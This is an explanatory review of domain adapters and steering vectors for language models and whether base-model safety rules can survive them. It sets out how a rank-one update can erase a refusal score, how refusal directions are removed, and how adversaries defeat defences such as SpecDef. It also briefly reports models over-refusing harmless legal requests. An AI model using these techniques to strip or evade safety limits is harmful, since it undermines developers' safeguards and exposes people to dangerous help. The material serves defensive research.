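# Swappable domain adapters for language models, and whether the base model can limit them

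## What adapters and steering sets are, and what it would mean to limit them

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers usually set these weights by training the model first on a huge body of text, which gives it language and facts, and then on examples and feedback that shape its conduct, including which requests it declines. A hospital, law firm or publisher that wants a specialist model can take this finished model, called the base model, and load a small add-on that shifts it towards medicine, law or fiction without changing its weights. The add-on may be an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored in a separate file, or a steering set, a few directions that the software adds to the model's internal signals while it runs.

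Because such add-ons are easy to swap, a model's rules of behaviour could be split between them and the base model. The base model would carry fixed, universal rules, such as refusing to help anyone make a bomb. Each add-on would carry the norms of one trade, which govern what the model will do in that field and how, as distinct from what it knows. With a medical add-on, the model would talk plainly to a clinician about lethal doses, and with a fiction add-on, it would write a convincing murderer. Professions have already written down many of their norms. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for finance, medicine and law, lists competence and compassion among the principles for doctors, and diligence, confidentiality and duties to former clients among the rules for lawyers.

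*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the case for the exchangeable layer, arguing that a system serving someone in a particular role should follow the standards proper to that role, and not simply that person's preferences. The closest written form of the fixed layer is the policy framework in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). Its first tier holds immutable restrictions on content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material, and the company that provides the model must implement them. The second tier holds rules that the provider or the builder of an application chooses, and the third holds the user's own wishes. Nothing in a later tier may override an earlier one. The paper acknowledges that these are ambitions, and that whether anyone can carry them out depends on the technology. For adapters, the technical question is whether a rule fixed in advance can hold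 whichever adapter someone loads.

### How LoRA works

The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed it in *LoRA* (2021) to solve a storage problem. One retrained copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred specialist versions would need about 35 terabytes. With LoRA, the hundred versions fit into roughly 354 gigabytes because they share one base model and each adds only 35 megabytes.

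Much of what a language model does is multiply lists of numbers by matrices. Call one of these matrices W and the incoming list x, so that the output is Wx. Ordinary retraining changes the entries of W. LoRA freezes W and places two thin matrices beside it: A, which has only r rows, and B, which has only r columns. A boils x down to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers back to full length. The output becomes

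(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

The update is the product BA, and r is its rank. For any x, the correction BAx is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so the adapter can push the output in at most r independent directions.

Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out behaving exactly like the base model. Training on examples from the new domain then adjusts A and B but leaves W unchanged. Hu and colleagues also multiply the update by a constant, α/r, which reduces some of the retuning needed when they change the rank. One can fold this constant into B, and many authors just write BA. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives essentially the same recipe five years later.

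An operator can use the finished adapter in two ways. The first is to keep W and BA separate and add their outputs as the model runs, which lets a single base model in memory serve many adapters. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) does this with a collection of domain experts, using a router to choose among them for each query, and commercial adapter services use the same arrangement. The second is to merge the adapter into the model by computing W + BA once and storing the result in place of W. A merged model runs as fast as the original. Anyone who still has B and A can subtract their product to recover W, but a person who receives only the merged file has a single matrix, with nothing in it to distinguish the base model's weights from the adapter's changes.

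Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the saving in size. This open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) passes a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, as Raj records in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). A square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the matrix. That percentage measures the size of the file, not the size of the change in behaviour, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can alter every entry of W.

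### How steering works

Steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers passed from one layer to the next, and leaves its weights unchanged. Many traits of the model's output seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) treat this correspondence as a working assumption that may hold only approximately or locally, and argue that steering needs no more than that.

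To find a direction, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in the trait of interest, for instance the same question followed once by a refusal and once by a helpful answer. They run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and take the difference of the averages:

v = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it).

The result v is a steering vector. While the model writes, the software replaces the activations x at the chosen layer with x + λv, where λ sets the strength. A positive λ strengthens the trait and a negative λ weakens it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early version that uses a single pair and adds the vector at one position in the text. Contrastive activation addition, the version Raj studied, averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position as the model generates its answer.

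For Llama 3.1 8B, such a vector holds 4,096 numbers, 1/32 as many as the rank-16 update worked out above. A steering set is a collection of such vectors. *VISPA* (2026) keeps an extensible pool of vectors for human values, selects the ones relevant to each input, and applies them to both healthcare and general questions.

The choice of layer and strength matters a lot. Raj built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, in four models. For each behaviour he picked the layer where steering worked best, then the strength that gave the largest effect without lowering performance on three tests of general ability by more than a set amount. He then fixed the settings and tried them on fresh questions. When the permitted loss was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit. At three points 72.7% did, and at five points 76.8%. Settings that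 passed could still damage abilities that the three tests did not cover.

Adapters and steering sets can have the same effect on a model. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a direction whose removal makes a model stop refusing in one domain, then trains a small adapter to produce the same shift on its own. A limit on only adapters or only steering could therefore be bypassed by using the other.

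### What "frozen" means

A "frozen" base model is one whose stored weights, W, stay the same when someone loads an adapter. The model's answers can still change, because they now depend on Wx + BAx, and the adapter supplies the second term. If safety training left W with an output that leads towards a refusal, BA can add one that leads away from it. Steering also leaves the weights intact but changes the signals running through them.

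Tan and colleagues deliberately changed what a model refuses, so that a provider could lift refusals for qualified professionals, such as a vaccine researcher asking about a virus isolate. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96.4% of their expert-level questions on chemical security, but only 7.2% with a chemistry adapter loaded. Refusals on cybersecurity hardly changed, going from 98.0% to 98.7%, but refusals on biosecurity had an unintended drop from 93.3% to 75.2%.

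*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) goes further and assumes, based on earlier work, that a LoRA trained for a domain leaves the combined model without refusals on harmful prompts. That is too strong as a general claim, because the chemistry adapter kept most of the refusals outside its field. However, Tan and colleagues trained it specifically to keep them, which most people who build a medical adapter don't aim to do. A small adapter file can also still make a large change to the model. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) proved that adapters of sufficient rank can, under mild conditions, turn one network into another.

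### Where a limit could sit, and whom it would face

A limit on adapters has to sit somewhere, and there are four candidate places.

The developer can train the limit into the base weights before release, hoping it survives later changes, or someone can impose it on the adapter's update, either during training or afterward. The usual way to limit the update is projection, which removes the part that lies along directions that matter for safety. *SafeAnchor* (2026) presents a method for adapting one model to several domains in turn and compares it with Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update, and O-LoRA, which assigns each domain its own subspace.

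A limit can also be a check that runs beside the adapter, typically a second model, called a guard, that reads the requests or the answers. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama Guard as taking a numbered list of forbidden categories and replying with a verdict and the number of the category it found. Loading an adapter into the main model doesn't change the guard. Finally, a limit can be a rule about who may load what. In the deployment Tan and colleagues envision, the provider keeps the adapters on its servers, verifies a user's credentials and loads the adapters those credentials cover. The user receives answers but no weights.

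Ostermann and colleagues expect control to come from this kind of mixture. They write that steering alone provides no guarantees of safety or robustness, and that other components would have to enforce the global constraints.

How useful these limits are depends on whom they have to restrain. The mildest case is a careless adapter author, who wants a good specialist model and accidentally breaks something while making it. A likely example is SQPsychLLM-8B, a model fine-tuned for mental-health support. Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) found in *PsychEthicsBench* that it often implied that it held professional credentials. They suspect the cause was its training data, which consisted entirely of conversations between therapists and clients. Presumably nobody intended this. All four places are useful against a careless author, who has no reason to fight the limit and will accept a safeguard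 that comes with the tools.

A hostile author is harder to deal with. This person publishes an adapter that does competent legal or medical work but also does something harmful, and waits for others to load it. Because the author controls only the file, whoever loads it still controls the base model and the surrounding software, and can inspect the update, project it or add a guard alongside it. *You Snooze, You Lose* proposes a cleaning step at this stage and compares it to static analysis, the automatic inspection of program code before it runs. However, an author who knows which inspection to expect can design the file to pass it.

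Someone who holds all the weights can skip the projection, switch off the guard and ignore the loading rule on their own machine. Only a limit inside the base weights stays with the model, and the holder can retrain those weights too. *Personalisation within bounds* acknowledges that its own tiers have this weakness. It assumes that companies act in good faith, or at worst that regulators make them, and it notes that once a model such as Meta's LLaMA is open, anyone with the skill and computing power could run their own version. A report that a limit "held" therefore means little unless we know which of these people it held against.

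### Refusal rates, attack success rates and professional norms

Most experiments on these questions report either a refusal rate or an attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of requests in a given set that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that it answers, so lower is safer. On the same harmful requests, the two rates add up to nearly 100%. They can fall short because a garbled reply counts as neither a refusal nor a success.

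Both numbers depend on the counting method. Shen and colleagues counted refusals in two ways, by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases and by having another language model judge them. For HuatuoGPT-7B, a medical model, the refusal rate on the same questions was 90.6% by phrase search and 5.9% by the model judge.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates from different studies often cannot be compared at all. The studies may use different requests, judges or model settings, and one may count a single attempt where another takes the best of many. The paper likens this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. It covers only attacks made through prompts, not those that alter weights, but the warning also applies to adapter studies because they too need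 a set of requests, a judge and a choice of settings. A fall in refusals within one study, under one judge, is much better evidence than a gap between two studies.

Even a sound measurement of refusal would be only a proxy for adherence to professional norms, because a model could refuse every question about explosives and still help users violate those norms. Anichkov and colleagues wrote 3,433 requests that each conflict with a clause in one of fifteen Russian-language professional codes. The requests look like office work, such as a notary asking for wording for a deed or a procurement officer asking for a justification for choosing a supplier, so no ordinary list of harms would cover them. Eleven of fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode produced the offending text for most of the requests, usually without a warning.

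Refusing more questions doesn't solve the problem either. Shen and colleagues had a language model check answers to mental-health questions for eight kinds of ethical breach. By that model's count, Qwen2.5-14B, a general model, refused 17.8% of the questions, and 84.8% of its answers passed as ethical. Med42-Llama-8B, a medical model, refused 32.0%, and only 37.5% of its answers passed. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small open-weight models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt claimed professional authority for them, which would make the models less useful to a criminal lawyer.

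Tests on text cannot cover every norm. Anichkov and colleagues examined 745 clauses from professional codes and found that a written answer could breach only 155 of them, because the rest govern what the professional does.

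## What theory says about whether a frozen model can limit an adapter

Experiments can show that the adapters tested left a model's refusals in place, but a base-model constraint has to hold for every adapter that anyone might load, which only a proof can establish. Theorists have asked whether an adapter that overrides the constraint exists, whether a cap on adapter size would exclude it, and whether a developer can make it slow to find. Their proofs concern simplified networks, so how well the results apply to real language models depends on the assumptions.

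### Does an overriding adapter exist?

Zeng and Lee begin with a model that has no nonlinear steps, only L square matrices applied one after another. Multiplied together, these make a single matrix. Suppose someone wants the model to behave like a different matrix, and call the difference between the two E. If every layer may carry an adapter of rank R, then the closest the adapted model can come to the target is

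smallest possible error = σ_{RL+1}(E),

where σ_j(E) is the j-th largest singular value of E. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank of a matrix is the number of them that are not zero. The ranks of the adapters add up across layers, so the error vanishes once RL reaches the rank of E. In a model with one layer, the adapter needs the same rank as the change it has to make.

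Real networks put a nonlinear step after each matrix. In a fully connected network this is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Zeng and Lee get round it by raising the biases, the constants that each layer adds, until nothing in most layers is negative and ReLU has no effect there. They then split the frozen network into blocks of M layers, and each block imitates one layer of the target network. Adapters that reproduce the target exactly exist if

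R ≥ (largest rank of the difference between a target layer and its block) / M.

No rank can exceed the width D of the network, so R ≥ D/M is always enough. The paper checks this on small networks of width 16 with two frozen layers for each target layer, where the formula gives a rank of 8. The error fell to almost zero at rank 8, and at lower ranks when the frozen network had already learned something close to the target.

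For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the theorem compares a frozen model with a target of the same size. It requires the adapter's rank R to be at least G/2, where G is the largest rank gap between corresponding blocks of the two models. A rank of half the embedding size (the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers) is always enough. The target can be any transformer of that size, including a version of the same model that never refuses anything. So if a base model meets the theorem's assumptions, no choice of frozen weights can enforce a rule against every adapter of that rank. The proof covers only what the adapted network itself computes, not a separate program that caps the probability of certain outputs.

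This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't describe the adapters that people normally load. A model with a width of 4,096 would need rank 2,048. At that rank, A and B together hold as many numbers as the matrix they modify, so the adapter is no longer small. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) puts typical ranks below 256. The theorem also assumes that the weight matrices are invertible, which is a mild assumption because random matrices are invertible with probability 1. It further assumes that the trainer can change the biases and that the network has no skip connections. Real transformers do have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer.

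The required rank is high because the theorem covers turning any model into any other. Removing refusals can be a much smaller job. Suppose the model computes a refusal score at one layer,

s(x) = uᵀWx,

where u is a fixed vector of length 1 and uᵀ means taking the dot product with it, and suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above zero. Let B be −u and let A be uᵀW. Then

uᵀ(W + BA)x = uᵀWx − (uᵀu)(uᵀWx) = 0

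for every input x, because uᵀu = 1. B has one column and A has one row, so this update has rank one. It also leaves alone every part of the layer's output that is perpendicular to u, which is how a model could lose its refusals and keep most of its skills. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an update takes 8,192 numbers.

A developer could spread refusal over many scores, but this would give limited protection, because a single shift in the output can lower several scores at once, though the update must be larger than for one score.

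It is not yet known how closely real models resemble this picture. Tan and colleagues' chemistry adapter, described above, started from a single direction linked to refusal, which suggests that the resemblance can be close. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can disrupt the late layers that turn a model's internal representation of safety into a refusal, while leaving the representation itself in place. A defender who checked only the score could therefore find it intact even though the model had stopped refusing.

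*When Safety Routing Breaks* locates the damage in the late layers, which also weakens the case for containing adapters by confining them to those layers. Support for that approach comes from Zeng and Lee, who prove that if someone freezes the first layer of a random network and retrains all the others, the result can't match even a one-layer target exactly, however many weights change. But exact agreement on every input is a much harder goal than ending refusals.

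More recent theory explains why the rank an adapter needs depends on the job. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, studies a single attention head, the component that decides how much each word draws on each of the others. The paper takes a desired change to the head and weights each direction of that change by how much the task's inputs use it. Let T_r be the sum of the squared singular values of the weighted change after the r largest. Under the paper's assumptions, the smallest error at rank r lies between

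c · min(T_r, √T_r) and min(T_r/4, √(2T_r)),

where the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Directions that the task never uses drop out, even if they are large in the weights. By the same logic, an adapter meant only to end refusals on harmful requests doesn't need to spend any rank on directions that matter only for poetry or arithmetic.

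A defender would want the lower bound, because it limits how close any adapter of rank r can get to the target, but it is the weaker of the two bounds. In Conangla Planes's worked example, where no target probability is below 1%, the constants in the two bounds can differ by a factor of about 20,000. The bounds also cover only the attention probabilities, whose effects later layers may amplify or cancel. Finally, they measure the distance to one fixed target, while many different targets would satisfy someone who wants a model to stop refusing.

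### Does limiting the size of the update help?

The size of an update is a separate matter from its rank. The spectral norm of an update Δ, written ‖Δ‖, is the largest factor by which Δ can lengthen a vector. It puts a ceiling on how far any update can move the refusal score:

|uᵀΔx| ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ‖x‖.

Suppose that a harmful request has a refusal score of 4, that the model refuses when the score is above 0, and that the input x has length 10. An update with a spectral norm of 0.3 can move the score by at most 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the score stays at 1 or above and the model still refuses. An update with a norm of 0.5 can lower the score by 5, to −1, so the refusal can fail, although an update in a different direction would leave the refusal intact. The refusal can fail only if the norm is at least 0.4. The rank-one update described above always meets this threshold, because uᵀW must have a length of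 at least 0.4 to turn an input of length 10 into a score of 4.

The bound holds regardless of who made the update or why. Even someone who knows every weight in the model can't move this score by more than 3 with an update of norm 0.3.

Wang and colleagues build such a cap into the adapter. Their update is

Δ = 2BᵀSA,

where S is a diagonal matrix of limits chosen in advance, and B has r rows, so that its transpose plays the part that B plays in ordinary LoRA. The trainer adjusts two free matrices, and a formula called the Cayley transform converts them into A and B. It stacks the free matrices into one tall matrix, calls the top r rows X and the rest Y, and sets Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY. It then returns (I − Z)(I + Z)⁻¹ on top of −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Whatever the free matrices contain, the resulting A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

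The rank-one case shows why this caps the update. A and B are then single vectors whose lengths, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = 1. The product ab is therefore at most ½, so the norm of the update, 2sab, can't exceed the limit s.

Wang and colleagues prove that this construction can produce every update within the limits and no others. It therefore restricts training no more than the cap requires, but a cap of 0.5 in the example above would still allow the worst update of size 0.5.

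Their experiments measured forgetting and stability in training, not refusals. In one, they took a model that recognises objects in photographs and adapted it to read house numbers. With ordinary LoRA, its accuracy on the original task fell from about 80% to below 10%. With the capped version, its accuracy stayed high and it learned the new task about equally well. Several of the uncapped methods made updates more than ten times as large as the cap, so at least in this case the larger updates worsened forgetting and did little to help the model learn the new task. On a language model with 70 billion weights, the cap lengthened training by only about 9%.

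For a whole network, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a theorem of the same form as the toy bound. They define a safety gap, which is how far the model falls short of the best possible model in the (logarithmic) probability it gives to approved answers on a set of safety data. If training moves the weights by a distance of at most ε, then

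gap after training ≤ L_s · ε + gap before training,

where L_s is a limit on how fast the safety score can change anywhere within that distance. In the toy case L_s is 10, the length of the input.

Their experiment supports the general pattern. The tighter they held Llama-2-7B to its starting weights, the less its gap grew. The model also had more trouble learning the new task than when they left the weights free and mixed safety examples into the training data. The "safety" data was a general set of instructions covering summaries, reasoning and similar tasks, so the experiment tested whether the model kept its earlier training, not whether it kept its refusals.

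The difficulty with the theorem is L_s, which we can read off in the toy case but nobody knows for a deep network. Safe estimates of it are enormous because a change in an early layer passes through every later layer, and the guarantee must hold even if each one stretches the change as much as possible. If each of 32 layers can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor is 1.5³², or about 430,000. A real change almost never lines up with the worst direction in every layer, but a cap small enough to satisfy the guarantee would leave the adapter unable to learn anything.

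Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, avoid having to know L_s by adding noise. Each time the model runs, the software adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every weight. A safety score averaged over this noise can't change abruptly, however jagged the underlying network is. If the average score is p before training, and training then moves the weights by a distance d, the new average is at least

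Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a true certificate, covering every possible retraining within distance d, including a hostile one.

The guarantee is useful only when d is very small. For the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the paper establishes an average safety score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. With these values, the guaranteed score falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.003, to 0.50 at about 0.0038, and to 0.02 at 0.01. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, which used a different model and a rival method for limiting update size, the update to a single matrix reached about 2.5, a distance at which the guaranteed score is effectively zero. Guaranteeing even a score of 0.5 there would require a σ of about 2, some 650 times larger, and the model would have to keep working under that much noise.

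The same figures show that a worst-case guarantee covers much smaller changes than the random ones a model can tolerate. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 250, and it still scores 0.9. Random changes are nearly harmless because almost none of them points in a dangerous direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues call their guarantee loose, and they found that a short move in the worst directions makes every ability collapse. Moving the weights in the direction taken by training on harmful data had a more selective effect. It quickly destroyed the model's safety but left its scores for maths, code and general knowledge intact. An adapter's author doesn't choose directions at random, so a model's tolerance of random changes gives little assurance that it will withstand an adapter.

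If the direction matters so much, it seems natural to limit the direction of an update and not its size. This is the idea behind projection. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a reason for caution. Close to the base model, they approximate the damage to a safety skill as

damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ now lists the changes to all the weights, and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sharply the model's answers on safety data respond to them. If F is large along only a few directions, then training that starts out perpendicular to those directions looks safe.

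Training may not stay perpendicular to the sensitive directions, because the direction of steepest improvement turns as the weights change. Suppose it turns towards the sensitive directions with strength γ. After training for time t, movement along those directions, weighted by F, is roughly γt²/2. The damage is half the square of that, or γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, so refusals can look stable for a while and then fail quickly.

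The proof assumes that the base model is already perfect on the safety data, and it covers only the early part of training. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ in real models because that takes too much computation. Instead, they used a simpler score of how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions. When they retrained all the weights, this score separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones with one exception, but with LoRA the score was not clearly related to harm. For adapters, the theory therefore describes one way safety could fail but doesn't show that it is the usual way. The theory also applies mainly to methods that choose safe directions at the start. A projection applied to the finished update removes anything along the protected directions, regardless of how it arose during training, but it can miss sensitive directions that have shifted during training.

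A limit on size or direction works only if someone applies it. A company that trains its own adapters can use Wang and colleagues' construction. A platform that loads other people's files can calculate the norm of BA from the two thin matrices, then shrink or reject any update that is too large. It would also have to control the software's scaling factor and account for adapters that run together, since two updates of norm 0.3 can add up to a norm of 0.6. With those controls, a cap has an advantage over inspection because a hostile author can't design a file to get around it. The certificate from Chen, Wei and colleagues requires more cooperation, because the operator has to keep adding the noise. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can skip both the limit and the noise.

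### Can a developer make the search slow?

A developer who releases a model's weights can't supervise what people load into it, but might be able to make new adapters hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility through the curvature of the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce.

Suppose the loss along one weight w is ½Lw², where L is the curvature. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηL, where η is the learning rate. If η is larger than 2/L, each step overshoots by more than the last and training blows up. The same learning rate normally applies to all the weights, so the most sharply curved direction sets the pace for the rest. The number of steps in Rosati and colleagues' general bound for gradient descent is

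(L × distance to the solution)² / ε²,

where ε is how flat the loss must be before training can stop. For well-behaved losses and the best method that uses only slopes, the number grows with √L instead. Both go up with L. In practice there is also a floor, because many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one in a million. If the curvature is high enough, every learning rate is either too large to be stable or too small to have any effect.

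Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of a network has a lower bound that rises with the largest singular values of its weight matrices. Their method, SpecDef, raises those values without changing what the model computes. For example, a layer with a single weight of 2 gives the same output as two consecutive layers with weights of 20,000 and 0.0001. Adding 0.0001 to the smaller weight doubles the output, whereas adding it to the original weight of 2 barely changes it.

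SpecDef decomposes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. It multiplies the largest singular values by α to get W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ, then adds a compensating layer C = UΣΣ′⁻¹Uᵀ. The product CW′ equals W, so the model behaves as before. In the main experiments, the researchers altered the top 25 singular values in five layers. Even with α at one billion, scores on four tests of general ability each changed by no more than one point.

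They then tried to retrain protected models on hazardous biology. Most had first gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods, and TAR trains a model to resist later tampering. Each run stopped when the model passed 60% on a multiple-choice test or broke down, becoming at least twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. The table gives averages over three runs at the lowest and highest of five learning rates, with α set to 10,000 for SpecDef.

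| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy before | After retraining, lowest rate | After retraining, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.2% | 60.7% in 93 steps | 60.9% in 10 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% in 120 steps | 67.1% in 20 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% in 510 steps | 65.1% in 23 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% in 510 steps | 61.8% in 66 steps |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | 19.5% in 10 steps, broke down | 19.5% in 10 steps, broke down |

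TAR appeared to work at the lowest learning rate the researchers tried, but at the highest it failed after 66 steps. SpecDef prevented retraining at every rate they tried, and the attempts left the model broken.

The result most relevant to adapters comes from retraining a model with 20 billion weights using LoRA. Without SpecDef, the model took 193 to 580 steps to pass 60%. With α at 10,000, every run broke down. But with α at 1,000, the model reached 67% in 16 steps at the lowest learning rate, although at least one of the runs became unstable. SpecDef with too low an α can therefore make harmful training faster, because steeper slopes speed up learning until they are steep enough to make it break down.

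SpecDef also held against three training methods designed to cope with high curvature, when α was large enough. It doesn't hold against someone who understands how it works, and Rosati and colleagues prove that this weakness extends beyond SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about the other parts of a network, a method can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. An informed adversary can then reduce the largest singular value from M to M^(1/k), which makes the model about k times as large.

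The adversary's overhead grows linearly with k, while the defender's multiplier has to grow exponentially to keep up. On a model with 360 million weights, undoing SpecDef took about 4 times as many weights when α was 100,000, and about 10 times as many when α was 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might deter a hobbyist, but it would barely hinder a funded group. The paper concludes that controlling the speed of training can help against accidents and unskilled misuse but can't provide security against a capable adversary.

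A more basic problem for swappable adapters is that SpecDef blocks training on all data, which the authors list as a limitation. A hospital that wanted to train a harmless medical adapter on the protected model would fail just as someone training a bioweapons adapter would. The authors suggest that later methods might slow training only on particular kinds of data.

### What the theorems leave unsaid

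A proof that an adapter exists doesn't show how to find it. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that Zeng and Lee's theorem concerns what an adapter can express, not how many examples it takes to learn one. The theorem also doesn't cover the error that remains when gradient-based training picks the adapter, which *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) studies. The theorem could therefore understate or overstate the risk to a base model's constraint. A rank-16 adapter may be enough to override the rule even though the transformer theorem doesn't guarantee it, and an adapter that does exist may need more harmful examples than a careless adapter author would supply by accident.

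The distance theorem limits the average gap, and a small rise in that average could mean slightly weaker refusals everywhere or the complete loss of refusals for one rare kind of request. The limit also applies equally to wanted and unwanted changes. A medical adapter is supposed to make the model franker about lethal doses, and that change counts toward the same limit as one that makes the model useful to a poisoner.

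The results about speed concern the number of steps needed to train an adapter on a particular copy of the model, so they don't apply to an adapter that already exists. Since SpecDef leaves the model's function unchanged, an adapter trained on the original weights should also work on the protected copy, provided the software adds the adapter's output alongside the altered layers. A developer could therefore keep the original private, train approved medical and legal adapters on it, and release them with the protected model. But if the original weights have ever been public, anyone else can train adapters on them.

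## Experiments that give a model the norms of a profession

A model with swappable adapters should give the answer that suits the adapter it is running. Suppose a user types, "My father has started forgetting things. Can he still change his will?" A clinician would ask when the forgetting began and suggest an assessment, because some causes of memory loss are treatable, but would leave the question about the will to others. A lawyer would find out whether the client is the father or the child, who may stand to inherit, and then explain what the law requires of a person making a will. A novelist would treat the question as a line of dialogue, and might have the child hide the diagnosis from the rest of the family. With any of these adapters, the model should decline to help the child forge a signature.

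None of the three answers is a refusal, so measuring the refusal rate can't distinguish them. Most experiments still test only whether an add-on can get a model to answer requests it used to refuse in one field while it still refuses them in others. This measures how precise the add-on is, but covers only the part of a profession's norms that concerns which questions to answer.

### An adapter for authorised professionals

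PALETTE, whose chemistry adapter appeared above, is designed for professionals whose credentials the provider has already checked. Tan and colleagues sort requests into three sets. Safe requests are open to anyone. Allowed requests break the general rules but are legitimate for this user's work. Disallowed requests are everything else, including requests on harmless topics that are off-limits for a particular role.

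To choose its refusal direction, PALETTE runs an automatic search for one that affects allowed requests strongly and other requests as little as possible. Tan and colleagues then train a small adapter in one block of the model by comparing the block's output with a target. For an allowed request, the target is the original output shifted away from refusal. For a safe or disallowed request, the target is the original output itself. The adapter's training error is the average of

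‖adapted output − target‖²,

so any change outside the allowed field adds to the error.

The selectivity comes from this training, not from the direction. When Tan and colleagues tried to allow only hate speech by removing the direction without training an adapter, refusals fell below 5% in all five of their general-harm categories: hate speech, violence, disinformation, sexual content and illegal activity. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers, which has no term to preserve other behaviour, also reduced refusals outside the intended category. Allowing violence that way cut refusals on illegal activity from 100% to 12.9%, whereas the PALETTE adapter for violence left them at 85.2%.

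The choice of disallowed examples also matters. Before the main training, Tan and colleagues did a short trial run to find the disallowed requests whose refusals weakened most, and added these to the training set. With the hate-speech adapter, the model refused 85.7% of disinformation requests when they included this step and 63.2% when they left it out. An adapter author therefore has to know which neighbouring fields are at risk, and the base model neither supplies that knowledge nor makes the author use it.

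The main test used questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tan and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and kept 590 questions that an older model, Llama 2, refused. They trained on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. The comparison method, CAST, is a form of conditional steering that acts only when a request's activations resemble those of the allowed field. The table gives refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

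| Allowed field | Method | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | Conditional steering | 22.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 79.1% |
| Chemistry | PALETTE | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | Conditional steering | 34.8% | 35.9% | 41.0% | 73.9% |
| Biology | PALETTE | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
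| Cybersecurity | Conditional steering | 2.2% | 12.3% | 4.1% | 71.8% |
| Cybersecurity | PALETTE | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The adapters were much more precise than conditional steering, but they still changed the model's behaviour outside their own domains. The chemistry adapter's effect on biology could be due to the overlap between the two sciences. But the cybersecurity adapter had its largest side effect on the general harms, where the share of requests that the model answered rose from 0.7% to 14.8%, and a provider who checked only the neighbouring technical fields would have missed this increase.

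Tan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can mislead badly, as the mental-health results above showed. They also graded the answers, which provides a check. The chemistry adapter raised the share of correct chemistry answers from 2% to 51%, so the model was doing more than dropping its refusal phrases. Correct biology answers rose from 5% to 18%, so the leak released some real knowledge too. With conditional steering for chemistry, 39% of biology answers were correct.

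In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the number of disallowed training examples raised correct refusals from 92.1% to 96.4%, but lowered the share of allowed requests that the model answered from 89.6% to 83.9%. A provider can choose the balance between the two by adjusting the mixture of training examples, though none of the mixtures that Tan and colleagues tried restored the base model's 99.8% answer rate on allowed requests.

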